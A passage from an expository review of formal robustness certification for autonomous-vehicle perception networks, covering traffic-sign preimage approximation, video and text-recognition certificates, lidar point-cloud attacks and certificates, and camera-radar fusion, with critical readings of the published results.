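In *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025), Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues rebuilt the program as PREMAP2 and tested it on colour photographs of traffic signs. The original chooses which unit to split by finding the one that divides a set of random sample images most evenly. PREMAP2 scores units mainly by how much relaxation error a split would remove. It also draws fresh samples when a part of the perturbation set has too few left, skips branches where the samples show nothing worth refining, and carries the consequences of each split back to earlier layers. When the researchers switched off each change in turn, the new scores mattered most, and skipping branches also helped. Carrying the consequences back to earlier layers made little difference because the benefit barely exceeded the extra computation.

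The photographs came from GTSRB, a German collection of traffic signs, at 32 by 32 pixels. Each test placed a rectangular patch at a random position in the image. The patches ranged from 3 by 3 to 6 by 6 pixels, or 0.9% to 3.5% of the image. Each of the 27 to 108 colour values inside the patch could vary over its full range, while the other pixels stayed fixed. Each case had a time limit of ten minutes on a computer with one ordinary graphics card.

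Björklund and colleagues tested two networks. The fully connected one has about 1.1 million weights but only 900 ReLU units. The convolutional one, which slides small filters across the image as most vision networks do, has fewer than 50,000 weights but 33,664 ReLU units, and is harder to verify. The researchers compared PREMAP2 with the original PREMAP, which they had to adapt to handle convolutional networks, and with ProbSpec, another group's preimage program, which splits the ranges of pixels instead of units. The table shows how often each under-approximation reached 90% of the preimage's estimated volume. "Hard cases" are those in which at least one of the programs needed to split.

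| Program | Network | Reached 90%, all cases | Reached 90%, hard cases | Mean time, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREMAP2 | fully connected | 85% | 79% | 109 s |
| PREMAP2 | convolutional | 70% | 68% | 204 s |
| PREMAP | fully connected | 50% | 32% | 310 s |
| PREMAP | convolutional | 36% | 30% | 392 s |
| ProbSpec | fully connected | 29% | 4% | 396 s |
| ProbSpec | convolutional | 13% | 5% | 488 s |

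PREMAP2 clearly improves on both competing methods, though it completes only about two and a half times as many hard traffic-sign cases as PREMAP, somewhat less than the threefold gain reported for patch attacks in the paper's introduction. For over-approximations, PREMAP2 reached its target in 94% of cases on both networks, but many of those cases were trivial. Most patterns leave the class unchanged, so the whole perturbation set is often already within 10% of the preimage's size.

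The 85% is the share of cases in which PREMAP2 mapped most of the safe region, however large or small that region was, not the share of signs proved safe. A completed case can therefore include any number of patterns that cause a stop sign to be misclassified. For example, if 40% of a patch's possible patterns could change the class, PREMAP2 would complete the case by mapping 54% of all patterns as safe.

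The patch's position affects the running time as much as it did for the digits. Patches near the centre of the image, where the sign is, took longer than patches near the edge. The tests used random positions, so they mix stickers on the sign with stickers on the background. Each result covers only one position. A 6 by 6 patch fits into a 32 by 32 image in 729 positions, and checking all of them for one photograph would take about 41 hours at the convolutional network's average of 204 seconds each.

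The program also handles shapes other than rectangles. In one demonstration, Björklund and colleagues marked out a jagged triangle on a photograph of a stop sign to imitate a sunbeam. Sunlight only adds brightness, so they let each pixel in the triangle range from its original value up to pure white. The approximation grew quickly once the bounds were tight enough to guarantee anything, then more slowly as it approached the 90% threshold. This set of images is closer to a physical event than an arbitrary patch is, but the demonstration covered only one photograph.

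### What the percentages mean

The polytopes are sound, meaning that every image inside an under-approximation keeps its class, subject to the rounding problems that affect all verifiers. The percentages are less certain because nobody can compute the exact volume of such regions in 108 dimensions. Both programs instead estimate it by drawing random images and counting how many fall inside. Björklund and colleagues describe their quantitative guarantees as exact rather than statistical, but acknowledge in their discussion of confidence intervals that the volumes are not exact. *PREMAP* also includes a theorem that the method is sound and complete for claims such as "at least 90% of this set keeps its class", but the published algorithm compares an estimated volume with the threshold, so an answer close to the threshold can be wrong.

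PREMAP2 adds confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which recomputes the estimate many times from samples drawn from the original ones, with repeats allowed. With the default of 2,000 samples, most of the 90% intervals were less than one percentage point wide. Björklund and colleagues confirmed that their ordinary estimates fell inside the intervals at least as often as expected, but that check compares one sampled quantity with another, not with the true volume. Bootstrapping can also miss rare failures. If none of the 2,000 samples changes class, no resampled set will contain a failure, and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%.

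Rare failures matter because they can lie near the corners of a high-dimensional box, where random samples seldom land. Suppose a bound on the margin depends equally on all 108 values in a 6 by 6 patch. If each value is random and uniform, the sum has a standard deviation of 3, and the worst pattern lies 54 from the average, or 18 standard deviations. Suppose also that the class changes for every pattern more than halfway to that corner. Fewer than two random patterns in a million get that far, so 2,000 samples will almost certainly find none, and the estimated safe share will be 100%. An attacker can produce the worst pattern directly by setting every value to one end of its range.

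This also explains a surprising comparison in *PREMAP*. For one digit and an L∞ radius of 0.04, the verifier α,β-CROWN had produced no result after 267 seconds, while PREMAP reported 100% coverage with two polytopes in three seconds. α,β-CROWN was trying to rule out every counterexample, which an estimated coverage of 100% does not do.

The safe share also differs from the probability that a real patch leaves the sign readable, because it weights all colour patterns equally. Nearly all of those patterns look like television static, whereas graffiti has strokes and blocks of one colour, and a sunbeam brightens neighbouring pixels together. Patterns in which all 108 values lie within 10% of white make up one part in 10^108 of the volume. A safe share of 99.99% could therefore exclude every patch of bright glare that a camera records.

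PREMAP2's optional prior is meant to reduce this mismatch. The user supplies a function that gives each image a weight, and the program replaces its counts with weighted totals. The polytopes remain sound whatever the weights are, but the percentage changes meaning, and the program directs more of its effort to where the weight is high. Björklund and colleagues demonstrate this on a dark photograph of a sign. A pixel in the patch keeps full weight up to the brightness of the brightest pixel in the photograph, and above that its weight falls steadily to zero at pure white. The patch's weight is the product of its pixels' weights. Reflectors and lamps stay in the set but count for less. With these weights, patches outside the sign appeared even less important than before.

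The brightness prior still treats each pixel separately, so a typical pattern still looks like static, only dimmer. A prior for real graffiti would have to favour patterns with shapes, but PREMAP2 draws its samples uniformly before weighting them. Björklund and colleagues measure how well this works with the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each sample. For the brightness prior, it was at least 30% of the number of samples. They warn that below about 1% the estimates need a very large number of samples, and a prior concentrated on recognisable graffiti would fall far below that. Someone would also have to establish how often each kind of graffiti occurs on real roads.

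Other researchers do offer yes-or-no guarantees against every pattern in a patch, usually by changing the network. One approach that Björklund and colleagues describe limits how much of the image each part of the network receives, then combines the parts' answers. If a network takes 100 local votes and a patch can affect at most 12 of them, the patch can change the gap between two classes by at most 24 votes, so a lead of 25 is safe against any pattern. This approach lowers accuracy on clean images, a trade-off that *PatchCURE* (2024) aims to reduce. PREMAP2 has the advantage of working on networks that are already trained, but the voting guarantee is more useful against deliberate attacks.

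### Unfamiliar inputs and influential pixels

A traffic-sign network gives an answer even when the image contains no sign. One remedy is to add an output for "unfamiliar", trained on examples unlike the normal ones. Approximating the preimage of that output then shows which inputs the network is certain to flag. An earlier program, INVPROP, computes over-approximations of the familiar region, so anything outside them is a certified outlier, while anything inside is only probably familiar. PREMAP2 adds under-approximations, and any input inside those is a certified non-outlier, so only inputs between the two boundaries remain uncertain.

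Björklund and colleagues tested points on a plane, using a small network trained on two separate clusters. On an ordinary processor, they approximated the region it treats as familiar from inside in 6.9 seconds and from outside in 2.9 seconds. INVPROP had needed 12 seconds and a graphics card for a looser outer boundary. The result is convincing in two dimensions, but the test included no images, and the certificate covers only the network's verdict. If the network had learned to treat a snow-covered sign as familiar, that verdict would still be certified.

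PREMAP2 also slides a 4 by 4 patch across a speed-limit sign and records how much of the preimage remains at each position. The area around the digit "5" was the hardest to approximate, plausibly because other speed limits differ only in that digit. A further test combined a sign with three unrelated pictures, and the patches that could change the answer were always on the sign. In about a fifth of those runs, the program found no patch that could change the answer. It estimates preimage volumes from random patterns, so this result does not rule out a pattern chosen by an attacker.

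### Video

A car's camera supplies a sequence of frames, and a network can use the motion between them. *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (Wu and Kwiatkowska, 2019) studies a network that classifies video clips in two stages. VGG16, a large image network, extracts features from each frame, and a recurrent network, which has a memory, processes those features in order and classifies the whole clip. The videos show people doing things such as playing the piano or throwing a hammer, not traffic. The researchers took one frame per second, at 224 by 224 pixels, much larger than the traffic-sign images. The paper acknowledges both the Mobile Autonomy and FUN2MODEL grants.

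They measured changes in optical flow, the apparent movement of each pixel from one frame to the next. The perturbation set is a norm ball around the clip's sequence of flows. The method adapts the grid and two-player game described earlier for single images, replacing image features with flows. A gradient-guided search finds misclassified videos, which give an upper bound on the maximal safe radius. A tree search raises the lower bound, using estimates that never exceed the remaining distance to a misclassification.

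For a hammer-throw clip, the lower bound reached 52.95 after 1,000 steps and the upper bound fell to 5,670.31 after 20. The true radius could be anywhere between these bounds, which differ by a factor of 107. For a gymnastics clip, the bounds were 146.61 and 2,100.45, which differ by a factor of 14. Computing the gradients took about 30 minutes per frame, and as the tree grew, a single improvement to the lower bound could take hours. Wu and Kwiatkowska report bounds for individual clips and give no success rate over a test set.

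The lower bound also assumes that the grid is fine enough that the class cannot change between neighbouring points. The formula for this uses distances between videos, while the grid measures distances between flows. How the two distances relate depends on how the flow is computed, and Wu and Kwiatkowska do not pursue this. Their brightness experiment shows that the relation matters. Brightening a frame barely altered its flow, so two videos can have almost identical flows but very different pixels. They treated brightness as a separate perturbation with its own lower bound. A vehicle driving out of a tunnel would need this brightness bound, because the flow bound would not cover the change in light.

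### Reading text

Number-plate readers and some navigation systems need to turn a photograph of a word into letters. In *STR-Cert*, Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska (2024) certified three networks for this task, each with about 500,000 to 700,000 weights. Two straighten the word, extract features and read them in sequence with a recurrent network. The third is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and predicts all the letters in parallel. Shao and colleagues believe theirs was the first certification method for text recognition and for the vision transformer. CORDIS lists the work among the project's publications as a technical report under submission.

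The method propagates linear bounds through every step, including some that ordinary image classifiers do not have. One of the sequential networks predicts a symbol for each narrow slice of the image, then deletes repeats and blanks, so that "ff-l-yy" becomes "fly". A slice's symbol can therefore change without changing the word. For each slice, the verifier lists every symbol that could score highest somewhere in the perturbation set. If a slice has more than three candidates, one of them must alter the word, and the verifier stops without certifying the result. Otherwise it checks every combination. The method also refines its bounds using the fact that the symbol probabilities add up to 1, which earlier bounds did not use.

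Shao and colleagues used the first 200 correctly read images from each of six collections. The most relevant to driving is SVT, whose words come from street-level photographs. For the transformer, they certified 97.5% of the SVT images at an L∞ radius of 0.001, 65.5% at 0.003, 58.5% at 0.005 and 29.5% at 0.01. For the two sequential networks, they certified only 34% and 19% at 0.005. Certification took 14 seconds per image for the transformer and 49 and 92 seconds for the others.

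These radii are very small. One colour step is about 0.0039, so at 0.001 and 0.003 the ball contains no other picture that such a file could store. Only the figures at 0.005 and 0.01 cover any visible difference, and that difference is one or two steps. The method is also incomplete, so a word without a certificate may still be robust. The sequential networks did badly partly because bounding errors build up from letter to letter, and their certified share dropped sharply for words longer than nine letters.

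Training against attacks raised the share of inputs that could be certified but, past a certain strength, sharply reduced reading accuracy. The pre-trained transformers that people use in practice for this task were too large to certify. Every network here takes an image of a single word as input, so another system must first find the word in the scene.

### The distance to a vehicle's camera

High-definition video has 1,920 by 1,080 pixels per frame and is a convenient yardstick for a vehicle camera, although resolutions vary.

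| Image | Numbers per image | Relation to the work above |
|---|---|---|
| Grey digit, 28 × 28 | 784 | the patch and radius tests in *PREMAP* |
| Colour traffic sign, 32 × 32 | 3,072 | Björklund and colleagues |
| Tiny ImageNet photograph, 64 × 64 | 12,288 | recent upper end for most certification methods, according to Shao and colleagues |
| Video frame, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | single clips in Wu and Kwiatkowska |
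| High-definition frame, 1,920 × 1,080 | 6,220,800 | not certified in any of these papers |

A high-definition frame has about 2,000 times as many numbers as the traffic-sign images, but that ratio overstates the difficulty of some problems and understates that of others. In the first layer of a convolutional network, a patch disturbs only the units near it. With filters of 3 by 3 pixels and 32 channels, a 6 by 6 patch reaches 2,048 units whether the photograph is small or large. But a sharper camera spreads the same sticker over more pixels. On a sign of 100 by 100 pixels, a sticker covering 3.5% of the area has 350 pixels, or 1,050 numbers that can vary, compared with 108 for the 6 by 6 patch. Deeper layers spread the disturbance further. Noise or a change of exposure affects the whole frame, so the number of disturbed units keeps growing with the size of the picture.

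The certified accuracy reported earlier from the 2026 verification competition was also measured on small photographs. Randomised smoothing works on full-resolution ImageNet photographs, but it needs many runs of the network per image.

Certificates of this kind are also too slow to check each camera frame as it arrives. The fastest text certificate takes 14 seconds, and a camera running at 30 frames per second delivers 420 frames in that time. The certificates can still support an assessment of selected images before a vehicle is released.

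The claim to be proved is also more complicated for a detector. A detector proposes thousands of boxes, then discards those with low confidence and those that overlap a stronger box. To certify that it will not miss a pedestrian, a verifier must show that for every altered image, at least one remaining box has the right class and overlaps her sufficiently, though it can be a different box each time. Proving this for one chosen box is simpler and would be enough, but the proof can fail even if the detector never misses her. To show that the detector will not report pedestrians who aren't there, the verifier must prove a claim about every box in the frame. None of the Oxford camera papers discussed here certifies a detector.

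Segmentation labels every pixel as road, kerb, person and so on, so a high-definition frame needs about two million classifications instead of one. Shao and colleagues mention detection and segmentation among the few tasks beyond classification to which certification had been applied, and the example they cite, *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021), relies on sampling. At the 0.1% risk per certificate considered earlier, a frame could contain about 2,000 invalid certificates on average. A method therefore has to require much stronger evidence for each pixel or leave the doubtful ones, which tend to lie along the edges of objects, unlabelled.

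Björklund and colleagues consider PREMAP2 ready for developing, debugging and certifying neural networks, and leave transformers and larger convolutional networks for future work. Their results support using it to debug small networks, where a map of the weak spots on a sign is useful even without a proof for every pattern. For certifying a camera system, the results cover only a sign that someone has already found, cropped and reduced to 32 by 32 pixels.

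## What has been proved about lidar networks?

In the Oxford study of lidar networks, published in 2019, Wicker and Kwiatkowska presented a search algorithm and proved two theorems about it, but gave no certificate for any object. Researchers elsewhere later produced certificates for point clouds, mostly for networks that classify a single object already separated from its surroundings.

### From points to a class

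Kim and Kaur (2024), in *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception*, describe point clouds as sparse, irregular and unordered. The points are few and unevenly spread, they don't lie on a grid, and their order in the file has no meaning. A network that takes the coordinates as one long list might give a different output if two points swapped places.

PointNet avoids this by first processing each point separately. The same small network converts every point's three coordinates into 1,024 numbers, called features. PointNet then keeps only the largest value of each feature across all points, a step called max pooling. This leaves 1,024 numbers regardless of how many points there are or what order they come in. A final network converts these numbers into a score for each class.

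VoxNet puts the points back on a grid, the cubes of occupancy probabilities described earlier. Three-dimensional filters slide through the grid much as an image network's filters slide across a photograph. Pooling shrinks the result, and a final network computes the class scores.

### Why pixel distances suit point clouds badly

A norm ball compares two inputs number by number. If one laser pulse fails to return, the new cloud has one point fewer, and a point in the original has nothing to be compared with. Swapping two points in the list leaves the shape unchanged but can produce a large distance. Wicker and Kwiatkowska add that shifting every point slightly, each in its own direction, can make an object unrecognisable to a person. In VoxNet, a small change to every value would give every empty cube some probability of containing an object, which is unrealistic.

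Harmless changes can also be large in this measure. When a car turns by 60°, a point one metre from the axis of rotation moves one metre. A norm ball wide enough to contain the turned car would also contain point clouds in which every point had moved up to a metre in a different direction, and nobody could expect a network to classify those correctly.

### The smallest occlusion that changes the answer

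Wicker and Kwiatkowska therefore count deleted points. For a cloud x and a network N, they look for a subset x′ of x that solves

minimise |x| − |x′| subject to N(x′) ≠ N(x),

where the bars stand for the number of points. If the minimum is k, the network keeps its answer however an attacker chooses up to k − 1 points to delete. The minimum thus has the same role as the maximal safe radius of an image, but measured in points.

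To narrow the search, they use the critical point set, an idea from PointNet's designers. A point is critical if deleting it changes the pooled features, which in PointNet means it has the largest value for at least one feature. Suppose three points have two features each: A has the values (5, 1), B has (2, 4) and C has (3, 3). Pooling gives (5, 4), so A and B are critical and deleting C changes nothing. Deleting A changes the result to (3, 4) and makes C critical.

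For test objects of 2,048 points, the critical set usually contained 450 to 500 points, roughly a quarter of the cloud. PointNet's designers had taken this as a sign of robustness, since most points can disappear without affecting the answer. Wicker and Kwiatkowska argue that it is a weakness, because an attacker can use the critical set to choose which points to delete.

Their algorithm, Iterative Salience Occlusion, works as follows:

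1. Find the critical points and rank them by their influence on the network.
2. Go through them in that order, deleting each one unless its deletion would raise the network's confidence in the original class.
3. Stop deleting when the class changes. If the list runs out first, compute a new critical set and continue.
4. Try to put each deleted point back, and leave it in place if the cloud is still misclassified.
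5. Start again with a different order, until a stopping condition chosen by the user is met.

The first theorem states that an attacker can find PointNet's critical points without access to its internals, by deleting each point in turn and checking whether the scores change. It assumes that all the weights after the pooling step are non-zero. This assumption is not quite enough, because a ReLU that outputs 0 both before and after the deletion does not pass the change on. The method still worked well on real lidar objects, where it reduced PointNet's accuracy exactly as much as a version with access to the weights, although it took 24.28 seconds per object instead of 5.06.

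### Does the search cover every deletion?

According to the second theorem, a search that tries every order of the critical points finds a smallest occlusion if one exists. A complete search that found nothing would therefore prove that no deletion changes the class. The proof assumes that trying every order covers every possible deletion, and that step 4 removes any unnecessary deletions.

The test in step 2 breaks the first assumption. Suppose a cloud has only two critical points, A and B, and the network's confidence that it shows a car is 0.80. Deleting either point alone raises the confidence to 0.85, but deleting both lowers it to 0.30 and changes the class. This can happen with max pooling because the layers after it can combine features in any way. The algorithm does not delete either point first, so it never deletes both.

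The test can reject a deletion even when that single deletion changes the class. Suppose the scores are 0.40 for car, 0.35 for truck and 0.25 for other, and deleting one point changes them to 0.44, 0.50 and 0.06. The network now classifies the object as a truck, but the algorithm keeps the point because the score for car has risen.

The theorem is therefore false for the algorithm as published. For PointNet, a simple repair in principle is to drop the test and recompute the critical set after every deletion. The points not yet deleted from a smallest damaging set must then always include one that is currently critical, because otherwise deleting them would change nothing (leaving aside exact ties between points). The theorem is harder to repair for VoxNet, because every occupied cube has some influence on the network's answer. Wicker and Kwiatkowska therefore call only the most influential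 25% critical. The remaining cubes can still matter, and the proof does not show that a search based on that quarter would reach every damaging combination.

A complete search is also infeasible. It would have to try about 10^1000 orderings of 450 critical points, which would take longer than directly trying all of the roughly 10^616 possible deletions from a cloud of 2,048 points. The main experiments had time limits of a few seconds, so they certify nothing.

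### What the deletion experiments found

Wicker and Kwiatkowska trained both networks on two collections of synthetic objects, ModelNet10 and ModelNet40, which have 10 and 40 categories. They also used KITTI, the source of the real lidar recordings mentioned earlier. They attacked 200 test objects for each network and compared the results with those of random deletion. The table shows the percentage of objects classified correctly.

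| Network and data | Deletion | None deleted | 25% deleted | 50% deleted | 75% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet, KITTI | random | 73.0 | 72.5 | 72.0 | 68.5 |
| PointNet, KITTI | targeted | 73.0 | 49.5 | 37.5 | 0 |
| VoxNet, KITTI | random | 71.5 | 55.5 | 30.0 | 13.5 |
| VoxNet, KITTI | targeted | 71.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PointNet, ModelNet40 | random | 82.5 | 79.4 | 78.2 | 74.3 |
| PointNet, ModelNet40 | targeted | 82.5 | 17.9 | 4.1 | 0 |
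| VoxNet, ModelNet40 | random | 76.1 | 60.9 | 39.1 | 12.3 |
| VoxNet, ModelNet40 | targeted | 76.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For PointNet, the gap between random and targeted deletion widens when half the points are deleted. Random deletion still hardly affects its accuracy, but targeted deletion halves it on KITTI and nearly eliminates it on ModelNet40. The paper's headline result, that deleting at most 6.5% of the occupied input reduces accuracy to zero, comes from VoxNet on ModelNet40 and does not describe PointNet or either network on real lidar data. Wicker and Kwiatkowska write that every model fell below 10% accuracy when the algorithm could alter half the data, but PointNet still classified 37.5% of the KITTI objects correctly in that case.

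The KITTI test was much easier than perception on the road. Wicker and Kwiatkowska used hand-drawn boxes to cut 5,000 objects out of the scans, and kept only those with enough points to be easily recognised. The networks had to label each object "car", "truck" or "other". They did not have to find the object, separate it from the road or recognise it from a handful of distant points. A pedestrian could only have been labelled "other", so the test could not show whether a network would mistake one for a plant. The paper does include an example of PointNet classifying a man in a winter coat as a plant after 32 of his 2,048 points are removed, but that example comes from ModelNet40 rather than KITTI.

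### Certificates for turned objects

Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues at CISPA in Germany, ETH Zurich and the University of Illinois presented 3DCertify in *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (2021). They describe it as the first verifier for point-cloud networks. Their perturbation set contains every rotation of an object up to a chosen angle. This avoids the problem with norm balls, because all the points move together and the object keeps its shape.

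When an object turns, each point's coordinates follow sine and cosine curves, but the verifiers described earlier need straight lines. 3DCertify approximates each curve by a straight line in the angle and adds a bound on the error. For turns of up to 1° either way, the line misses the true position by at most about 0.00015 times the point's distance from the axis. At 60° either way, the error can exceed half that distance, which makes the bound too loose to be useful. Lorenz and colleagues therefore divide the range into pieces of 2° and certify each one separately. A range of 60° either way needs 60 pieces if the object turns about one axis, but 216,000 if it turns about all three.

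Lorenz and colleagues certified PointNet on clouds of 64 points, using 100 objects from ModelNet40. They had to leave out the network's alignment stages, known as T-Nets, because verifiers cannot bound them efficiently. For rotations of up to 60° either way about the vertical axis, they certified 95.7% of the objects that the network classified correctly. For rotations of up to 5° about all three axes at once, the figure was 58.7%. They also cite an attack on point-cloud networks that succeeded 95% of the time with three-axis rotations of no more than 2.81°, so Kim and Kaur's claim that rotating the input does not affect PointNet's classifications is too strong.

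Max pooling is the hardest operation for the verifier to handle. The verifier has to bound the largest of many values without determining which point supplies it, and the bound loosens as the number of points grows. 3DCertify reduces this loss of precision by pooling up to ten values at a time and then combining the groups. Even so, for rotations of up to 3° without splitting, the certified share fell from 93.5% with 64 points to 37.1% with 1,024.

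Lorenz and colleagues also let every point move independently by up to 0.01 in each coordinate, roughly 1% of the object's size, or about 4.5 centimetres for a car 4.5 metres long. With ordinary training, they could certify no objects. With training designed to make the network provable, they certified 91.4% of correctly classified objects for 64-point clouds, but ordinary accuracy fell from 85.7% to 77.6%. With the same training and 2,048 points, they certified 94.9%, and accuracy was 77.4%. For this kind of change, how the network is trained matters more than the number of points.

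*TPC* (2022), by Wenda Chu, Linyi Li and Bo Li, makes the same kind of claim using a statistical method. It applies randomised smoothing to the transformation. For rotation, it classifies copies of the cloud turned by random angles and derives a range of angles within which the most common answer cannot change. It also covers shearing, twisting and tapering. The method needs only the network's answers, so it avoids the difficulty with max pooling, but as with images, its guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier.

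### Certificates for added, moved and deleted points

A certificate for rotation does not cover missing points. *PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021), from Duke University, addresses this by classifying many small random samples of the point cloud and returning the most common answer. If an attacker has altered only a few points, most samples contain none of them.

Suppose a cloud has 1,000 points, an attacker moves 30 of them, and each sample contains 16. A sample then misses all the moved points with a probability of about 61%, so the attacker can influence at most 39% of the votes. As in the voting defence against image patches, the original class is certain to win if it led by more than 78 percentage points. With samples of 16 points, Liu and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 69.7% on ModelNet40, a statistical guarantee that covers any change to 30 points. An attack of the same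 size reduced the accuracy of ordinary PointNet to 0%.

*PointCert*, by Zhang, Jia and colleagues at Duke and Illinois (2023), removed the randomness. A hash function, a fixed formula that scrambles each point's coordinates into a number, assigns every point to one of many groups. The network classifies each group, and the label with the most votes wins. Adding or deleting a point affects only one group, so it can reduce the winner's lead by at most two votes. Moving a point can affect two groups, so it can reduce the lead by up to four. A lead of 200 votes is therefore safe against any 100 deletions or any 50 moves, apart from ties, which a fixed rule settles.

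Zhang and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 79% on ModelNet40, compared with 0% for *PointGuard*, when an attacker may add, delete or move up to 50 points in any combination. A lead of 200 votes requires at least 200 groups, so the network has to recognise an object from a small fraction of its points. Networks trained on whole objects do this badly, so Zhang and colleagues either train the network on such fragments or add a second network that fills in the missing points.

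This gives a sound version of the guarantee that the Oxford search was meant to provide. If the certificate covers 100 deletions, the smallest damaging occlusion must remove more than 100 points, and proving this takes one pass over the groups instead of checking 10^1000 orders. But the result is only a lower bound, and it applies to the voting classifier and not to PointNet on its own, which remains as fragile as Wicker and Kwiatkowska found it.

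*Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (Schuchardt and Günnemann, 2022), from the Technical University of Munich, instead adapts the norm ball to point clouds. Moving all 1,000 points of a cloud by 0.1 in the same direction gives an L2 distance of about 3.2, far outside a ball of radius 1. But if a classifier's output doesn't depend on an object's position, the move doesn't change it. Schuchardt and Günnemann prove that, for such a classifier, one can subtract the average movement before measuring the distance and keep the original radius. For a classifier whose output doesn't depend on rotation, they first rotate the altered cloud to match the original as closely as possible. The certificate then covers many more clouds without adding noise, but it still cannot handle points that appear or vanish.

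### Detectors that take in a whole scan

Most of the evidence about detectors that process a full scan comes from attacks. In *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (July 2026), Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues at the University of Wuppertal tested two established detectors, PointPillars and CenterPoint, and two recent ones, PillarNeSt and FocalFormer3D. They used five attacks and two driving datasets. The table shows results for three of the attacks on one dataset, nuScenes. Each figure is the percentage loss in average precision, a score that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are right. The first figure is for cars and the second is for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

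| Detector | Points moved | Points added | Points deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 10.0 / 23.9 | 85.4 / 36.5 | 25.9 / 17.7 |
| CenterPoint | 65.5 / 85.8 | 3.9 / 21.9 | 15.1 / 31.7 |
| PillarNeSt | 20.2 / 38.9 | 32.2 / 54.8 | 24.6 / 41.1 |
| FocalFormer3D | 38.9 / 81.5 | 7.8 / 31.8 | 20.6 / 34.8 |

A detector's weak points depend on how it divides up space. CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D use small cubes, and their scores fall most when points move. PointPillars and PillarNeSt use vertical columns, which makes them less sensitive to small movements but more vulnerable to added points. Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that recent detectors are as vulnerable as their predecessors. The table broadly supports this, since neither generation does better against all three attacks. However, the percentages are relative, and PointPillars scores much lower on unaltered scans.

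The attacks mostly made the detectors miss objects rather than report objects that weren't there. Attacks that moved points worked about equally well at every distance, even though nearby objects return more points. The dense objects that Wicker and Kwiatkowska selected from KITTI are therefore not necessarily harder to attack than sparse ones.

One of the five attacks used no knowledge of the detector's internals, and it reduced average precision by at most about 2.6%. The failure of one search method cannot establish strong robustness to such attacks in general, though Chandorkar and colleagues take it as evidence of that. The Oxford search against PointNet did equally well with and without access to the network's weights.

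When a lidar detector fails under attack, the cause may be a weak detector or an unusually strong attack. *Hi-ALPS* (2025) therefore grades perturbations into levels that demand increasing robustness, and uses them to compare six detectors. This makes the comparison fairer, but it is still testing rather than proof.

At least one certificate covers a full-scene lidar detector. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), who were at Illinois and Tsinghua University, with none from Oxford, designed *COMMIT* mainly for systems that combine camera and lidar, but also applied it to SECOND, which uses lidar alone. In a driving simulator, they placed one car in front of the vehicle and examined what SECOND would output if that car turned by up to 30° either way, or stood anywhere between 10 and 15 metres ahead.

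The method is a form of randomised smoothing that takes the median of each output, such as the detector's confidence or the position of a side of the box. On its own, it covers only small changes around one scan. To cover a range of angles, Huang, Li and colleagues repeat the calculation every 0.1° and use the guarantee at each step to cover the angles in between. The certificate depends on their assumption that, within each step, the scan changes most at the ends. They checked this by experiment but did not prove it.

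For turns of up to 20°, they certified in all 62 test scenes that the volume shared by SECOND's box and the true box would be at least half of their combined volume. At 25°, they could not certify this in any scene. They also tried to certify that the detector's confidence would stay above 0.8, their threshold for reporting a vehicle, and failed in every scene. A direct search found an angle in every scene at which the confidence dropped below 0.8, so the failures were not due to a loose bound. A car using that threshold could therefore discard a box whose position had been certified.

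The results for distance were worse. Even when the distance to the car in front varied only between 10 and 11 metres, Huang, Li and colleagues certified neither the overlap nor the confidence in any scene. The search found no failure of overlap in that range, so the method may have been too loose to certify overlap. Their certificate also does not cover boxes around objects that do not exist, which could make a vehicle brake for no reason.

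## Does combining sensors strengthen the guarantee?

Cars carry several kinds of sensor because each kind has different weaknesses. Low sun can blind a camera while radar, which measures distance and speed with radio waves, keeps working. *Modeling and Measuring Redundancy in Multisource Multimodal Data for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the usual argument for this redundancy, which is that the remaining sensors can still do the job if one fails or returns bad data. Adding sensors does not automatically give a stronger proof, because a certificate for a fused system has to cover errors in several sensors at once and errors in the step that combines their data.

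### Where the data meet

*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classifies fusion designs by when they combine the sensors' data. Early fusion joins raw readings or very simple features, for instance by adding radar distances to a photograph as an extra channel beside red, green and blue. One network then processes everything. Middle fusion gives each sensor its own network to extract features, and a later stage merges them, often on a bird's-eye-view map of the road. Late fusion processes each sensor's data separately until close to the output. In the simplest version, each sensor has a complete detector, and a program merges the detectors' lists of bounding boxes.

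A certificate for any of these designs needs a joint perturbation set, meaning the combinations of readings that the certificate covers. The simplest choice allows any image from one set together with any point cloud from another. This is cautious, but it includes combinations that no real scene would produce, such as a car turned 10° left in the image and 10° right in the point cloud. Alternatively, one physical quantity, such as the car's angle, can determine both readings. The resulting set is much smaller and easier to certify, but it leaves out every case in which the sensors disagree.

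The set should also include errors in calibration (the recorded position and angle of each sensor) and in timing. If a camera has rotated by 1°, a pedestrian 50 metres away appears about 0.87 metres from where the lidar places her. If one reading is 100 milliseconds older than the other and the car is travelling at 15 metres per second, the two measured distances to a parked car differ by 1.5 metres.

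In early fusion, these errors put lidar points on the wrong pixels before the network starts. In middle fusion, they put image features in the wrong place on the map, so the verifier has to bound the projection step as well as the networks. In late fusion, they don't change the detectors' outputs, but they can make the merging program count one pedestrian as two or discard a box that has no match.

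### Two certificates and one output

Suppose a fused network's margin is 1 − a − b, where a is the loss caused by changes to the image and b the loss caused by changes to the point cloud. Each can be anything from 0 to 0.6. If only the image or only the point cloud changes, the margin stays at 0.4 or above, so a verifier can issue a valid certificate for each sensor. If both change, the margin can fall to −0.2, and neither certificate covers this case because each assumes that the other sensor's reading is unaltered.

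For randomised smoothing, the trade-off between the sensors has a simple form. COMMIT, the method by Huang, Li and colleagues that the previous section applied to lidar alone, adds noise of strength σx to the image and σp to the point cloud. It combines an image change of size a and a point-cloud change of size b into the single quantity √(a²/σx² + b²/σp²). For a classifier with two classes, let Rx be the certified radius when only the image changes and Rp the radius when only the point cloud changes. The certificate then covers both changes together if

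(a/Rx)² + (b/Rp)² < 1.

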